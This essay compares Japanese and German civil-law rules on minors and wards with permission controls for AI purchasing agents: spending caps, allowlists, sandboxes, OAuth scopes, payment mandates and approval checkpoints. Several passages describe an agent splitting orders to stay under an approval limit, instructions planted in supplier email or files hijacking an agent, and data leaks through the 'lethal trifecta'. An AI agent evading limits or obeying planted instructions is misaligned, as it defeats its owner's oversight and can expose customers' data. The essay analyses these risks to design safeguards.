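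This rule is easy to apply, though it seems a strange way to protect a child. The neighbour needs to know only her age and whether she will owe anything. If the rule depended on value, a court might have to work out two years later what a used bicycle had been worth. Even a fair price would not make the purchase sensible, since she may already own two bicycles. The rule does delay good bargains, but a parent can approve those quickly.

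Applying the test to real estate takes some judgement about the size of the owner's costs, although it requires no figures for bicycles. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2004 that a child can accept a gift of land without consent even though the owner must pay property tax, because such charges are limited and economically insignificant. In 2010 it held that a child does need consent to accept a gift of a flat in a shared building, because the owner becomes liable for a share of the building's costs.

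The two defaults also fail differently. A list omits whatever its drafters did not think of, and Japan's list will include service contracts only once the 2026 act is in force. The rule for minors covered those contracts from the start because the customer has to pay. But it also covers purchases as small as a comic book or a bus ticket, and it would be unworkable without exceptions for allowances and similar spending. An AI agent's owner does not have to justify restrictions to the agent, so the owner can choose either default and needs to consider only which kind of mistake would do more harm.

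### When the curator refuses

A curator may refuse consent for bad reasons. Suppose a woman under curatorship wants to sell her house and move closer to a friend, but her curator, a son who expects to inherit the house, refuses. Under Article 13, she can ask the family court for permission in place of his consent. The court may grant it if the sale is unlikely to harm her interests, so she does not have to show that selling is the best choice. Once she has permission, nobody can cancel the sale for lack of his consent.

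The 2026 act keeps this procedure for people who need an assistant's consent. Article 5 has no similar procedure for minors, so a 17-year-old whose parents refuse to let her buy a motorcycle generally has to wait until she is 18. Specified assistance has no such procedure either, because a specified assistant can cancel listed acts afterwards but has no power to consent beforehand, so there is no consent for a court to replace.

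An appeal could also help an AI agent do its task, though it would protect the principal's interests, not the agent's. Suppose a hotel has ordered 400 chairs from the shop, and a checking program stops the agent from buying them because 18,000 euros is over the spending limit. Without an appeal, the shop would lose a good sale. The agent could appeal by sending the owner the hotel's order, the supplier's quotation and the program's reason for refusing.

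The owner would not have to apply the court's test. That test favours the ward because making her own decisions matters to her, even when they are merely acceptable. The owner loses nothing of that kind by refusing an agent, and can turn down a harmless purchase for a reason as minor as an untidy storeroom.

Appeals also create a risk that family courts hardly face, because an agent can rephrase a request dozens of times in a minute or try one approver after another until somebody agrees. An attacker who has planted instructions in a supplier's email could have the agent do the same. An appeal should therefore go to one named person and include the earlier refusal, and the action should stay on hold until that person answers. If the owner refused, nobody is left to appeal to, and the agent should ask again only if it has new facts.

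### How agent systems choose what to hold

Designers of agent systems often sort actions by whether they change anything outside the system and how hard the change is to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes five levels of what an agent can do. At level 1 an agent works only with the text it receives, and at level 2 it uses local tools without outside access. At level 3 it reads outside sources. At level 4 it writes drafts, pending records and other things that are easy to undo, and at level 5 it makes payments, final submissions and changes to official records. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, so approval does not move a payment to a lower level. The shop's 5,400-euro deposit is equally hard to recover whether or not the owner approved it.

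This scale concentrates on whether an act can be reversed and, unlike Article 13, mostly leaves out duration and open-ended liability. Suppose the agent ticks a box to accept a supplier's new terms. It has paid nothing and could untick the box for the next order, but the terms may oblige the shop to buy all its furniture from that supplier for two years. A designer who looks only at the tool call may class this as a minor edit to a web form.

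Designers must separately decide which steps a person has to approve. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the system always pauses at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent pauses because it judges that it should not continue alone. Article 13 works like a checkpoint, since the ward needs consent for a guarantee however well she understands it. In one of their examples, a public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped the checkpoint as the sorting became more accurate. Now an expert sees only the documents that the system classifies with low confidence. This reduces the number of approvals, but the expert no longer catches errors made with high confidence, and an agent can be confident and wrong. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement.

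An agent's emails can reasonably be classed as reversible when they go to colleagues, who can notice and correct a mistake such as a wrong invoice. An email to a supplier is different, because "yes, please go ahead" may form a contract. Rules for agents therefore need to separate outside recipients from inside ones, even when the agent uses the same tool for both.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses a default closer to the one for minors. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system refuses any consequential action that the current permissions do not expressly allow. The permissions can shrink when conditions change, even if the agent has not changed. If a market crash undermines the assumptions under which a firm tested its trading agent, the system can lower the agent's position limits, require human approval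 for its trades, or allow it only to make recommendations. The system must also make a new decision on any order it approved before the crash but has not yet sent. Shajari's tests with a simulated broker show that the program follows these rules in one field, but not that the rules prevent losses.

Shajari also does not treat all reading as harmless, because a request for information can disclose something or use up resources. The legal-advantage test fits agents badly here. A free price list puts the shop under no obligation, and a 15-year-old could accept it without asking anyone. But if the file contains an attacker's instructions, an agent that opens it may start forwarding the shop's mail. An agent could safely accept free things without consent only if a file could not influence what it does next, and nobody can guarantee that for current language models.

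Without the last item in Article 13, a father who needs consent to sell his own land could sell his daughter's land alone as her legal representative. An agent can create the same gap by handing part of a task to a second agent that has a payment card and looser rules. Safin and Balta note that errors become harder to attribute after such a handover, and recommend limiting the second agent's permissions as carefully as the first's. For the shop, this means an order needs the owner's approval whichever agent places it.

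### The chairs under each default

Suppose the owner copies Article 13 and lists the actions that need approval. The list doesn't mention chairs. A single 45-euro chair hardly looks like important property, but 18,000 euros' worth of chairs probably would. The result depends on whether the system evaluates each chair or the whole order, and on who decided what "important" means for this shop. The agent's tool may also report only the 5,400-euro deposit. A 6,000-euro limit on card payments would allow that deposit, and paying it would commit the shop to the remaining 12,600 euros.

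Under the default for minors, the agent has to ask because the order creates a debt. Nobody needs to evaluate the order, and the same rule covers the two-year supply terms that no list mentioned. But the rule also covers every box of printer paper, so an agent that places 60 orders a week sends the owner 60 requests, and the owner could easily miss the one for 400 chairs among those for staples and toner.

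For a small shop, the default for minors is still the better starting point, because the owner cannot foresee every way an agent might bind the business. The owner can then exempt routine orders one type at a time as approving them becomes a nuisance. With a list of acts that need consent, the owner would discover each omission only after an agent had acted without consent.

### Many small steps

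An agent can get around any limit on the size of a transaction by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose the owner requires approval for orders above 1,000 euros, and the agent is buying 400 chairs at 45 euros each. It can place 18 orders of 22 chairs, at 990 euros per order, and one order for the last four chairs, spending 18,000 euros without approval. The agent may do this without intending to avoid the limit. It may have learned that large orders fail and small ones go through, or the supplier's website may accept no more than 22 chairs at a time.

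When the law lists a type of act without an amount, splitting the act into smaller ones does not avoid the need for consent. A person under curatorship needs consent to borrow 10,000 yen just as she does to borrow a million, so if she divides a loan into a hundred small ones, each still needs consent. Items that depend on size are easier to evade. A dishonest builder could sell a new roof as a series of minor repairs, and Article 13 has no rule for when several contracts count as one. A judge might treat them as a single job, but the family would have to bring the case. The court can also require consent for additional acts, such as any contract with a door-to-door salesman, but it usually does so only after someone has noticed the pattern.

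Japanese law directly addresses one form of splitting in leases. Article 603 covers people who manage property without the power to dispose of it and may therefore grant only short leases. They can renew a building lease only in its last three months. This stops a manager from committing the owner for twelve years by renewing a three-year lease three times on the same day.

Other areas of law go further by restricting how transactions can be split. American banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and must count transactions together if they know one person made them in a day. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The European Union's 2014 directive on public procurement bars authorities from dividing a purchase so that it falls outside the rules, unless they have objective reasons. Unlike the American offence, the European rule depends on the effect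 of the division rather than its purpose. Effect is the better test for agents, because the owner would struggle to prove why an agent placed 19 separate orders but can easily add them up.

Some technical limits also check each call separately. Safin and Balta describe "tool fencing", in which the tool itself rejects calls with forbidden values. This is hard for a manipulated agent to get around, but a limit of 1,000 euros per call would still accept all 19 orders. Position limits like those in Shajari's trading example handle split orders better because they cap the agent's total holdings. Buying 100 shares ten times counts the same toward the limit as buying 1,000 at once.

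The shop could do the same for orders with a running total. The system would let an order through without approval only if

value of the new order + value of all orders in the past 30 days ≤ limit.

With a limit of 3,000 euros, the agent could place three orders of 990 euros, and the fourth would go to the owner. Some details determine whether this works:

- **Commitments:** the total has to include the full price of each order, not just the deposit.
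- **Window:** a limit that resets on the first of the month would let the agent spend nearly 3,000 euros on 31 January and the same again the next day. A moving window of 30 days prevents this.
- **Scope:** the total should cover all of the shop's agents and cards together. The system should also reserve the money as soon as it lets an order through, or two agents could pass the check at the same moment.

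A running total doesn't show whether the agent is placing a harmful series of orders or the shop is having a busy month. In December the shop may go over 3,000 euros every few days, and the owner will be tempted to raise the limit permanently. Safin and Balta recommend staging for actions that are hard to undo, and it could help here. The agent would save its orders as drafts, and once a day the owner would approve them together on one page, where nineteen small orders for the same chair would be easy to spot.

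Money is also unusually easy to add up. An agent might answer a supplier's friendly questions over ten emails and gradually reveal what the shop pays that supplier's competitors. Each answer seems harmless, and the system has no unit for adding them up. The owner can limit how many messages the agent sends to one outsider in a week, but that would stop a long argument about a late delivery as readily as a leak.

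## Standing permissions for allowances, businesses and daily purchases

A minor needs consent for almost every contract. This rule is workable only because civil codes also allow standing permissions, which give consent in advance to a whole class of acts within stated limits. The shop's owner needs something similar for purchases of staples and printer paper. How much a ward or an AI agent with a payment card can lose depends on the type of permission.

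### Allowances

Article 5(3) of the Japanese code lets a minor freely use property that a parent has released to them. If the parent named a purpose, the minor may use the property only "to the extent of such purpose," in the Japanese Law Translation version. If the parent named none, the minor may use it for anything. Suppose a mother gives her son 30,000 yen for textbooks and he buys a games console. Either of them can cancel the purchase because she released the money only for books, but the purchase would stand if the money were his ordinary allowance.

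Section 110 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Civil Code* (2002) adds a condition about payment. A contract that a minor makes without her parents' approval counts as effective from the outset if she "effects performance" with money that they gave her for that purpose or for free use. A third party, such as a grandmother, can also provide the money if the parents agree. To effect performance, the minor must actually pay, not just promise to.

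This is why section 110 lets a minor waste her whole allowance but does not let her go into debt by buying on credit. Suppose a 16-year-old buys a phone for 600 euros in twelve instalments of 50 euros, each of which she can afford from her allowance. After eleven instalments the contract is still pending. If her parents then refuse to approve it, the seller has to return 550 euros and take back a used phone. Once she pays the twelfth instalment, the contract is binding from the start.

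An AI agent's owner can copy this rule by letting the agent buy only what it can pay for immediately and in full from a prepaid balance. The order for 400 chairs would then fail even if the balance covered the deposit, because the shop would still owe the rest. The software has to enforce this limit because the owner, unlike the parents, cannot undo an order merely by refusing to approve it.

German lawyers disagree about why a minor's contract is effective under section 110. One view is that parents who hand over money silently consent to what the child will do with it, so a court can ask what they would have tolerated. Rodi (2021), in *Die Rechtsnatur des § 110 BGB*, concludes that the statute itself makes the contract effective. A 1910 case before the German Imperial Court involved a minor who had bought a lottery ticket for three marks from his pocket money, won 4,000 marks and spent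 3,200 of them on a car. The court held that the parents' permission to spend the pocket money did not extend to the winnings.

Refunds raise the same problem for agents. If a supplier refunds 2,000 euros to a prepaid card, the agent can spend the money again, perhaps on something the owner never considered. A separate cap on total spending would prevent this.

A child who can use a parent's card is no longer limited by an allowance. According to a leaflet from the card issuer Lifecard, when a child buys game items on a phone that holds a parent's card details, the family can in principle cancel the purchase under the Civil Code, but the parent is still responsible as cardholder and has a duty to look after the card. A card issuer has an obvious interest in this position, but the law review article *未成年者保護法理の意義とその揺らぎについての法理論* (坂東, 2014) also finds that the right to cancel works well for face-to-face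 sales and less reliably online. An AI agent with its owner's ordinary credit card can likewise use the whole credit line, whatever allowance the owner had in mind.

### Running a business or taking a job

A minor with permission to run a business has much more freedom. Under Article 6 of the Japanese code, a minor permitted to run one or more kinds of business has an adult's capacity in that business, including the capacity to buy stock on credit. Japanese lawyers generally read "kind" as a whole business, so parents cannot permit a stationery trade only for orders up to 100,000 yen. Otherwise every supplier would have to ask about the limit. Because the permission doesn't cap how much she can spend or borrow for the business, a bad year could cost her everything she owns. Her parents can revoke or limit the permission if she proves unable to cope with the business.

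German law deals with this risk by involving a court. Under section 112, the parents' authorisation takes effect only if the family court approves it, and they need the court's approval again to revoke it. The authorisation also excludes transactions for which the parents would need the court's approval, such as borrowing money. A 17-year-old with an authorised furniture shop could order the 400 chairs and owe the supplier most of the price, but she could not borrow that sum from a bank without the court's approval.

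Employment requires less caution, because an employee mostly receives money. Section 113 lets parents authorise a minor to take a job, and later restrict or revoke the authorisation, without involving a court. If they let her work in a bakery, she can sign the contract, give notice, and make the agreements that the work requires. She needs separate permission to spend her wages as she likes. If she has a guardian instead of parents and the guardian refuses, she can ask the court to authorise the job.

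Under Section 113, permission for one job also counts, in case of doubt, as permission for other jobs of the same kind, so she can leave the bakery and join another one. Many coding agents offer a similar extension when they ask to run a command, with a button that allows similar commands from then on. This broad reading suits a teenager, who changes jobs rarely and whose parents will probably hear about it, but an agent might use the extended permission fifty times in a morning. If its owner approves one order from a new supplier, the system should treat that as approval of that order only.

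### Daily purchases by adults

Some everyday acts need no permission. Under Article 9 of the Japanese code, nobody can cancel, on the ground of guardianship, an adult ward's purchase of daily household items or other acts of daily life. Article 13 exempts the same acts from the requirement of a curator's consent, and a court that extends this requirement to further acts cannot extend it to these. The code sets no price limit for daily purchases. A bag of rice clearly qualifies, but a refrigerator may not, so the shop assistant has to judge.

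The German rule, section 105a, is narrower, covering only everyday, low-value transactions by adults who are incapable of contracting. The contract counts as effective only once both sides have fulfilled it, so a man with severe dementia can keep the newspaper he has paid for, but a shop cannot sue him for the price of one he only ordered. The rule does not apply if the transaction puts the person or their assets in considerable danger. The usual example is selling schnapps to an alcoholic.

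These exceptions protect a ward's ordinary life from the guardian, so the guardian cannot withdraw them. An AI agent has no ordinary life to protect, so its owner can withdraw any exemption for small purchases. The German combination of low value, immediate exchange and an exception for danger is still worth copying. The exception for danger matters because a 20-euro plug-in for the shop's website may give its developer access to every customer's address.

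### The same devices in software

The legal permissions share a structure, although some parts of it are weak or missing. The table pairs each with the closest control for an AI agent.

| Legal device | Scope | Limit on loss | Withdrawal | Closest AI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | A stated purpose, or anything | The money released | Parents, for money not yet spent | Prepaid budget |
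| Business permission | A kind of business | None in Japan; court approval in Germany, with loans excluded | Parents; in Germany only with the court | Broad role with its own accounts |
| Employment permission (Germany) | A kind of work | Only acts connected with the job | Parents alone | List of allowed tools for one task |
| Daily purchases by adults | Everyday needs | Low value in Germany; no fixed amount in Japan | None by the guardian | Automatic approval of small purchases |

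An allowlist names the tools and commands an agent may use, or the recipients it may contact, without asking. If a shop owner lists five regular suppliers, the agent must ask before writing to a sixth. Allowlists are easy to check, but an entry can cover more than its author realises. For example, an entry that lets the agent email the printer supplier permits both a request for a price list and a promise to buy 10,000 reams of paper.

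A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's programs can reach only certain files and network addresses. It resembles an allowance, because the owner can give the agent copies of files that it may ruin. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a sandbox from the chipmaker NVIDIA that isolates each agent at the level of the operating system's core and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Sandboxes work well for programming, because the agent can do most of that work inside one, but less well for purchasing, because a real order has to reach a supplier outside it.

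Cursor, which makes a coding agent, combines these controls. Allowlists and sandboxing cover many commands, and a classifier judges the safety of only those actions that depend on context. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. The agent then receives an explanation and can try a narrower action or a different tool. Only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures show that standing permissions can save users many approvals, but they don't measure how many harmful actions got through. An explanation that helps an agent correct itself can also help a manipulated agent find a way around the block.

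### A payment mandate

Consumers can already use agents to find, choose and pay for goods, as National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) describes. Third parties and users themselves build many of these agents. A seller cannot tell from an order whether the agent's owner wanted it. Payment mandates address this by recording the owner's instructions in a signed digital document that other parties can check.

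Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company published in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, is a prominent example. In its original version, a purchase made while the owner is away works roughly as follows:

1. The owner describes the purchase and signs an intent mandate. It can state the goods, the price limit, the permitted sellers and an expiry time.
2. The agent takes the mandate to a seller, who returns a cart with the exact goods and price. The seller signs the cart and thereby commits to it.
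3. If the cart meets the owner's conditions, the agent can accept it without asking. A seller who doubts that the goods match the request can insist that the owner come back and confirm.
4. A separate payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and that the owner was not present.
5. If a dispute follows, the parties can compare the owner's instructions with the cart.

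When the owner is present, they sign the finished cart instead, which amounts to consent for a single act. The intent mandate is closer to money given for a purpose, except that the seller can read the purpose. The mother who gave her son money for textbooks had no way to tell the games shop what it was for.

The signature shows what the owner agreed to, but it doesn't correct flaws in the instructions. A mandate for "office chairs, at most 50 euros each, from any seller, until Friday" permits an order of 400 chairs at 45 euros each. To prevent that order, the owner has to state a maximum quantity or total price. A well-designed program would block the signing of any mandate without a limit on the total.

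### A delegated credential

The agent also needs access to accounts, such as the shop's mailbox. The owner could give it the password, but the agent could then do everything the owner can, including changing the password. A delegated credential grants only part of that access. The standard method on the web is OAuth, whose version 2.0 the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, published in 2012. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists its successor, OAuth 2.1, among the current ways to authenticate agents. In the common form, access to a mailbox involves these steps:

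1. The agent's program sends the owner's browser to the mail provider with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. Reading mail and sending mail can be separate scopes.
2. The owner logs in on the provider's own page and approves or refuses. The agent never sees the password.
3. The provider sends a short-lived code back to the program, which exchanges it for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the approved scopes.
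4. The program attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token covers the request and has not expired.
5. When the token expires, often after an hour, the program needs a new one. If the provider also issued a refresh token, the program can get it without asking the owner.

Step 5 weakens the expiry date much as twenty-year renewals weaken the French limit on guardianship. With a refresh token, the agent may keep its access for months after the owner has forgotten about it, even if each access token lasts only an hour. For an agent used to clear a backlog of invoices, the owner should either set an end date for the refresh token as well or not issue a refresh token.

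Scopes are also coarse. "Send mail" covers both a delivery enquiry and a signed contract, so the agent's own permission system has to tell them apart. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a technical authorisation can show that someone gave an agent access to an account, but not whether that person had the authority to do so or who is responsible for what the agent does there.

### What withdrawal leaves in place

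Withdrawing a permission stops future acts but does not undo past ones. Under section 183 of the German code, a person who has consented in advance can generally revoke the consent until the act takes place. Japanese lawyers also read the revocation of a business permission as applying only to future acts, although the Japanese code uses *torikeshi*, a word that elsewhere means cancellation from the beginning. If the 17-year-old's parents withdraw her permission on Tuesday, the business keeps the chairs she ordered on Monday and still owes the supplier for them. The rule protects suppliers, who could hardly trade with her if her parents could cancel past orders.

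Past acts are harder to define for an AI agent, because an approved order may wait in a queue for minutes or days. Shajari's system reconsiders approved orders that it has not yet sent, and identifies them by version numbers. Each change in the agent's authority creates a new number, and each approval carries the number current at the time. If the system approves a trade under version 41 and the agent's trading limit then falls, creating version 42, the program that checks orders before they reach the broker compares the numbers and blocks the trade.

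The comparison has to happen just before the order is sent. Some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the provider whether the owner has revoked it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. A signed payment mandate has a similar weakness, because the signature remains genuine after the owner changes their mind. Unless somebody checks whether the mandate is still in force, the seller may fill an order that the owner tried to stop.

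Withdrawing a permission also cannot take back information the agent has already obtained or shared. If the agent has read the customer list and sent it to a supplier, revoking the token only stops it from reading the list again.

### How users widen permissions

Users give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the program asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

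Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it next stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but the stated reasons for interruptions only partly support it. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). Another 17 percent interrupted because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 percent because they had already received enough help. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. Users might have caught dangerous actions too rarely for this reason to make the list, or they might have missed them.

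The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. People who dislike the agent leave long before their 750th session, so the experienced group consists of those who trusted it enough to stay. Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Almost all of this work is programming, where a user can test the result before releasing it, which a shop cannot do with an order for chairs.

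Full automatic approval also goes well beyond an allowance and is closer to turning eighteen. The lawyer 大沼 (2026) explains in *未成年者・若年者の消費者被害* that an 18-year-old in Japan who is still at school can sign an instalment contract or use a credit card without a parent's consent. The law accepts that risk because everyone has to become independent at some point. An agent's owner, however, can keep extending individual permissions for as long as that works.

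Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own agents on its models. About 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67 percent on the most complex ones. A parent would normally supervise the harder task more closely, but approving hundreds of steps becomes tiring. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

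Anthropic argues from its findings against rules that require a person to approve every action. The argument is reasonable for edits to a program, which the user can reverse. It is weaker for a payment or an email, which the user can't stop once the agent has sent it. In the sample, 0.8 percent of calls appeared irreversible. If only those calls needed approval, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would need it for about four, which a busy owner could read properly. The share would be higher for an agent that spends its day writing to suppliers, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible.

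### Harms that cost nothing to cause

A prepaid balance of 500 euros limits what the shop can lose through that card to duplicate orders, inflated prices and payments to a fake supplier, whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it. The budget limits debts only if it counts commitments as well as payments, and it doesn't limit other harms. The agent could send 2,000 customers' addresses to a stranger, or tell a trade association that a competitor sells stolen furniture, without spending anything.

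Money appears to be a poor measure of risk in Anthropic's data. Anthropic had Claude rate the possible harm from groups of similar tool calls on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. By these scores, a hospital that limited its agent's spending but not its access to records would leave the larger risk uncontrolled. The scores are useful only for rough comparison, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

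An AI agent's statements can also cost its operator money, even if its spending limit is zero. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the airline had to pay compensation.

Limiting the information an agent can read helps prevent leaks. The programmer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker may be able to get the data by planting instructions in that content. The shop's agent has all three, since its mailbox holds customers' letters, anyone can write to it, and it can reply. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of leak. The private data are usually the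 easiest to remove. An agent that orders printer paper does not need to read customers' letters, so giving it a separate mailbox for suppliers would be enough.

An agent can defame someone without using private data, and it can do so in a message to an approved recipient. The owner could read every message before it is sent, but the standing permission was meant to avoid such approvals. The owner could instead limit the agent to an order form where it fills in only the product, quantity and delivery date. The agent would then have little opportunity to defame anyone, but it could no longer negotiate a discount.

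## Acts done without consent and how they are cancelled, ratified or undone

Rules on consent don't prevent every unapproved act. A teenager may sign a contract without telling her parents, or an AI agent may place an order with a supplier that is not on its approved list. Civil codes determine what legal effect such an act has until it is ratified or cancelled, and how the parties return what they have exchanged if it is undone.

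### Voidable, pending and void

In Japan, a contract that a minor makes without consent is voidable, so it binds both sides unless someone on the minor's side cancels it. If a 17-year-old orders a motorcycle without asking her parents, the dealer can demand the price on the due date.

Under section 108 of the German civil code, the same contract is pending until her parents approve or refuse it. In the meantime, the dealer cannot demand the price and she cannot demand the motorcycle. If her parents approve, the contract counts as valid from the day she signed it, and if they refuse, it never takes effect.

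German law is stricter about unilateral acts, such as giving notice on a lease, which change another person's legal position without needing that person's agreement. Under section 111, a notice that a minor gives without the necessary consent is void, and her parents cannot make it valid by approving it later. They have to send a new one, by which time the deadline may have passed. The rule protects the landlord, who cannot refuse a notice as he could an offer and needs to know whether to look for a new tenant. Even if the parents consented beforehand, he can promptly reject a notice that comes without their written consent, unless they had already told him they consented. Japanese law has no separate rule for unilateral acts, so the notice stands until someone cancels it.

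Voidable acts correspond to an "act now, undo later" design, in which the agent's action takes effect at once and it is up to anyone who objects to get it undone. Pending acts correspond to "hold until approved". The two designs differ most when nobody is there to object or approve. If the shop's owner is away for two weeks, an agent that acts first may fill the storeroom with unwanted chairs, while one that waits for approval may leave the shop without printer paper. Void acts are closest to the actions a permission system refuses outright.

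A pending contract is only loosely comparable to a held action. Section 108 suspends the duties to pay and deliver, but the seller can still deliver the goods. The girl may have received the motorcycle, and may have crashed it, before her parents hear about the contract. Software that holds an agent's order, by contrast, keeps it from reaching the seller.

### Who can cancel and who can ratify

Under the Japanese code reproduced by Japanese Law Translation, an act can be cancelled simply by a declaration to the other party. The ward can do this without anyone's consent. Her legal representative, her heirs and anyone with the power to consent to the act, such as a curator, can also cancel it. None of them needs a reason or a court order. The seller has no right to cancel on this ground. The law treats a cancelled act as void from the beginning.

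Ratification makes the act permanently binding, and the code has stricter rules about who may ratify. A parent or curator can ratify as soon as they know that the act can be cancelled. The ward generally has to wait until the reason for the restriction has ended, for example when she turns 18, and she must also know that she could cancel. Without this rule, a dealer who had talked a 17-year-old into buying a motorcycle could talk her into ratifying the purchase the next day. Wards can ratify earlier if their guardian consents, unless they are adults under full guardianship.

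Some conduct counts as ratification even if nobody expressly ratifies the act. Article 125 lists full or partial performance, demanding performance, replacing the debt with a new one, giving security, transferring rights acquired under the act, and enforcing it through a court. The conduct counts only once ratification is possible, and not if the person reserves an objection. If the girl pays an instalment a month after her eighteenth birthday, the purchase may therefore become final.

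The right to cancel expires five years after ratification becomes possible or 20 years after the act, whichever comes first. For example, a girl who realises on her eighteenth birthday that she can cancel has until she turns 23 to do so.

German law reaches similar results in a different way. The parents approve or refuse the contract until the girl turns 18, after which her own approval replaces theirs. Turning 18 does not by itself make the contract effective. Section 108 also sets no deadline unless the other party demands an answer, so a forgotten contract can stay pending for years.

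Permission systems for AI agents seldom define what counts as approval after the fact. Under the promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*, for example, an order that nobody looked at helps the agent's record as much as one the owner checked. The Japanese rule on ratification suggests a better measure, under which an order would count in the agent's favour only if the owner had seen it and knew they could still object.

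### The chair order in both countries

Suppose the 17-year-old shopkeeper has no permission to run a business. She orders the 400 chairs and pays the deposit of 5,400 euros, and the seller delivers all of them. Before her parents find out, she resells 100 chairs to a café at cost, for 4,500 euros. Her parents did not consent to that sale either, but they are happy to let it stand.

| | Japan | Germany |
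|---|---|---|
| Before anyone decides | She owes the remaining 12,600 euros | She does not yet owe the 12,600 euros |
| The parents do nothing | The debt stands, but she can still cancel | The contract stays pending and the seller cannot demand payment |
| The parents approve | Nobody can cancel any more | The contract is valid from the start, and she owes 12,600 euros |
| The parents reject the order | The debt disappears retroactively | The debt never arises |

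If the parents reject the order, the financial result is much the same in both countries. The seller returns the deposit and takes back the 300 unsold chairs. For the other 100, the girl owes only the remaining enrichment, meaning whatever benefit she still has from them. If the café's 4,500 euros are still in her account, she owes all of it, and the seller has lost only time and transport costs.

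If she has spent 3,000 of the 4,500 euros on a holiday she would not otherwise have taken, she owes only the remaining 1,500 euros. The seller bears the loss of 3,000 euros and still has to return the whole deposit. But if she spent the 3,000 euros on rent, she owes the full 4,500, because she would otherwise have paid the rent with other money.

In Japan, the girl's resale of the chairs to the café does not ratify her purchase, because at 17 she could not ratify it alone. Her parents can ratify it, however, and if they knowingly approve the resale, a court may treat their approval as ratification. To avoid this, they should tell the seller that they still object to the purchase.

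### When the money is gone

The rule on remaining enrichment can produce odd results, as a Japanese case about a bank account shows. A man under curatorship secretly took his bank card from the desk drawer where his son, who was his curator, kept it, and withdrew more than 4 million yen from cash machines in 2007 and 2008. He spent the money on baseball tickets for colleagues, almost daily meals with friends, and covering part of the price of mobile phones he sold to customers. He then cancelled the withdrawals for lack of consent and demanded that the bank restore his balance. The bank's lawyer, 額田洋一, describes what followed in *被保佐人の保護と取引の安全*.

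The trial court held that the man had no enrichment left, because he had received nothing of value for the money. This follows settled case law, under which a ward who squanders money does not have to repay it. But in December 2010 the Tokyo High Court decided for the bank on another ground. The account terms required customers to report a curatorship in writing and excluded the bank's liability for losses before they did so. The High Court considered these terms reasonable, because a cash machine cannot check whether a customer needs a curator's consent. It did not rule on the enrichment.

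額田 objects that the usual rule rewards waste. A ward who gets his balance back can withdraw the same money again, so he has little reason to ask for consent. 額田 would treat money as remaining enrichment unless the ward lost it through theft, fraud or people exploiting his condition. He was defending the bank, but the problem is real. Before the reform that took effect in 2000, businesses raised a similar concern that a ward could buy shares, keep them if the price rose and cancel the purchase if it fell.

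The legal scholar 上山泰, whom 額田 cites, sees the right to cancel as a right to learn by trial and error. A man with an intellectual disability can buy a bad second-hand car, find out why it was a bad purchase, and try again. 額田 finds this persuasive for people with intellectual disabilities but fears it would encourage compulsive spenders.

The example of the shares is more relevant to AI agents. If a shop could cancel its agent's orders at will, it could have the agent buy stock whenever prices looked low and cancel whenever they fell further. Suppliers would soon charge agents more or refuse to deal with them. An agent's owner can get a limited right to cancel by agreement, for instance by letting the agent order only from suppliers who accept free cancellation within 24 hours. The price will then usually include the cost of that right.

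### Letting an agent act and checking the result

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge what an agent has done than to judge the code or command it proposes. They therefore designed GoEx, an early program that executed an agent's actions first and then let the user keep or undo the results.

For databases, GoEx offered two methods that happen to resemble the two legal states:

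- **Reversal:** The change takes effect at once. If the user objects, the program runs a second command, written by the language model, that is meant to reverse it. Other people can keep working in the meantime, but the reversal may fail.
- **Versioning:** The database keeps the transaction open until the user commits or rolls it back. This guarantees a clean return to the earlier state, but it slows the database down and other users may have to wait.

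For calls to online services such as the messaging program Slack, GoEx looked up the reverse action in a table. If the table had no entry, the language model wrote one, and the program recorded whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accepted that the model could be "wrong at most once" for each kind of call. One error may be tolerable for a deleted message but not for a payment of 18,000 euros. Developers who needed a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. GoEx could also test a reversal on a copy of the files or on a small imitation of the database, but the model wrote that test too. Patil and colleagues presented a design and did not measure how often the reversals worked.

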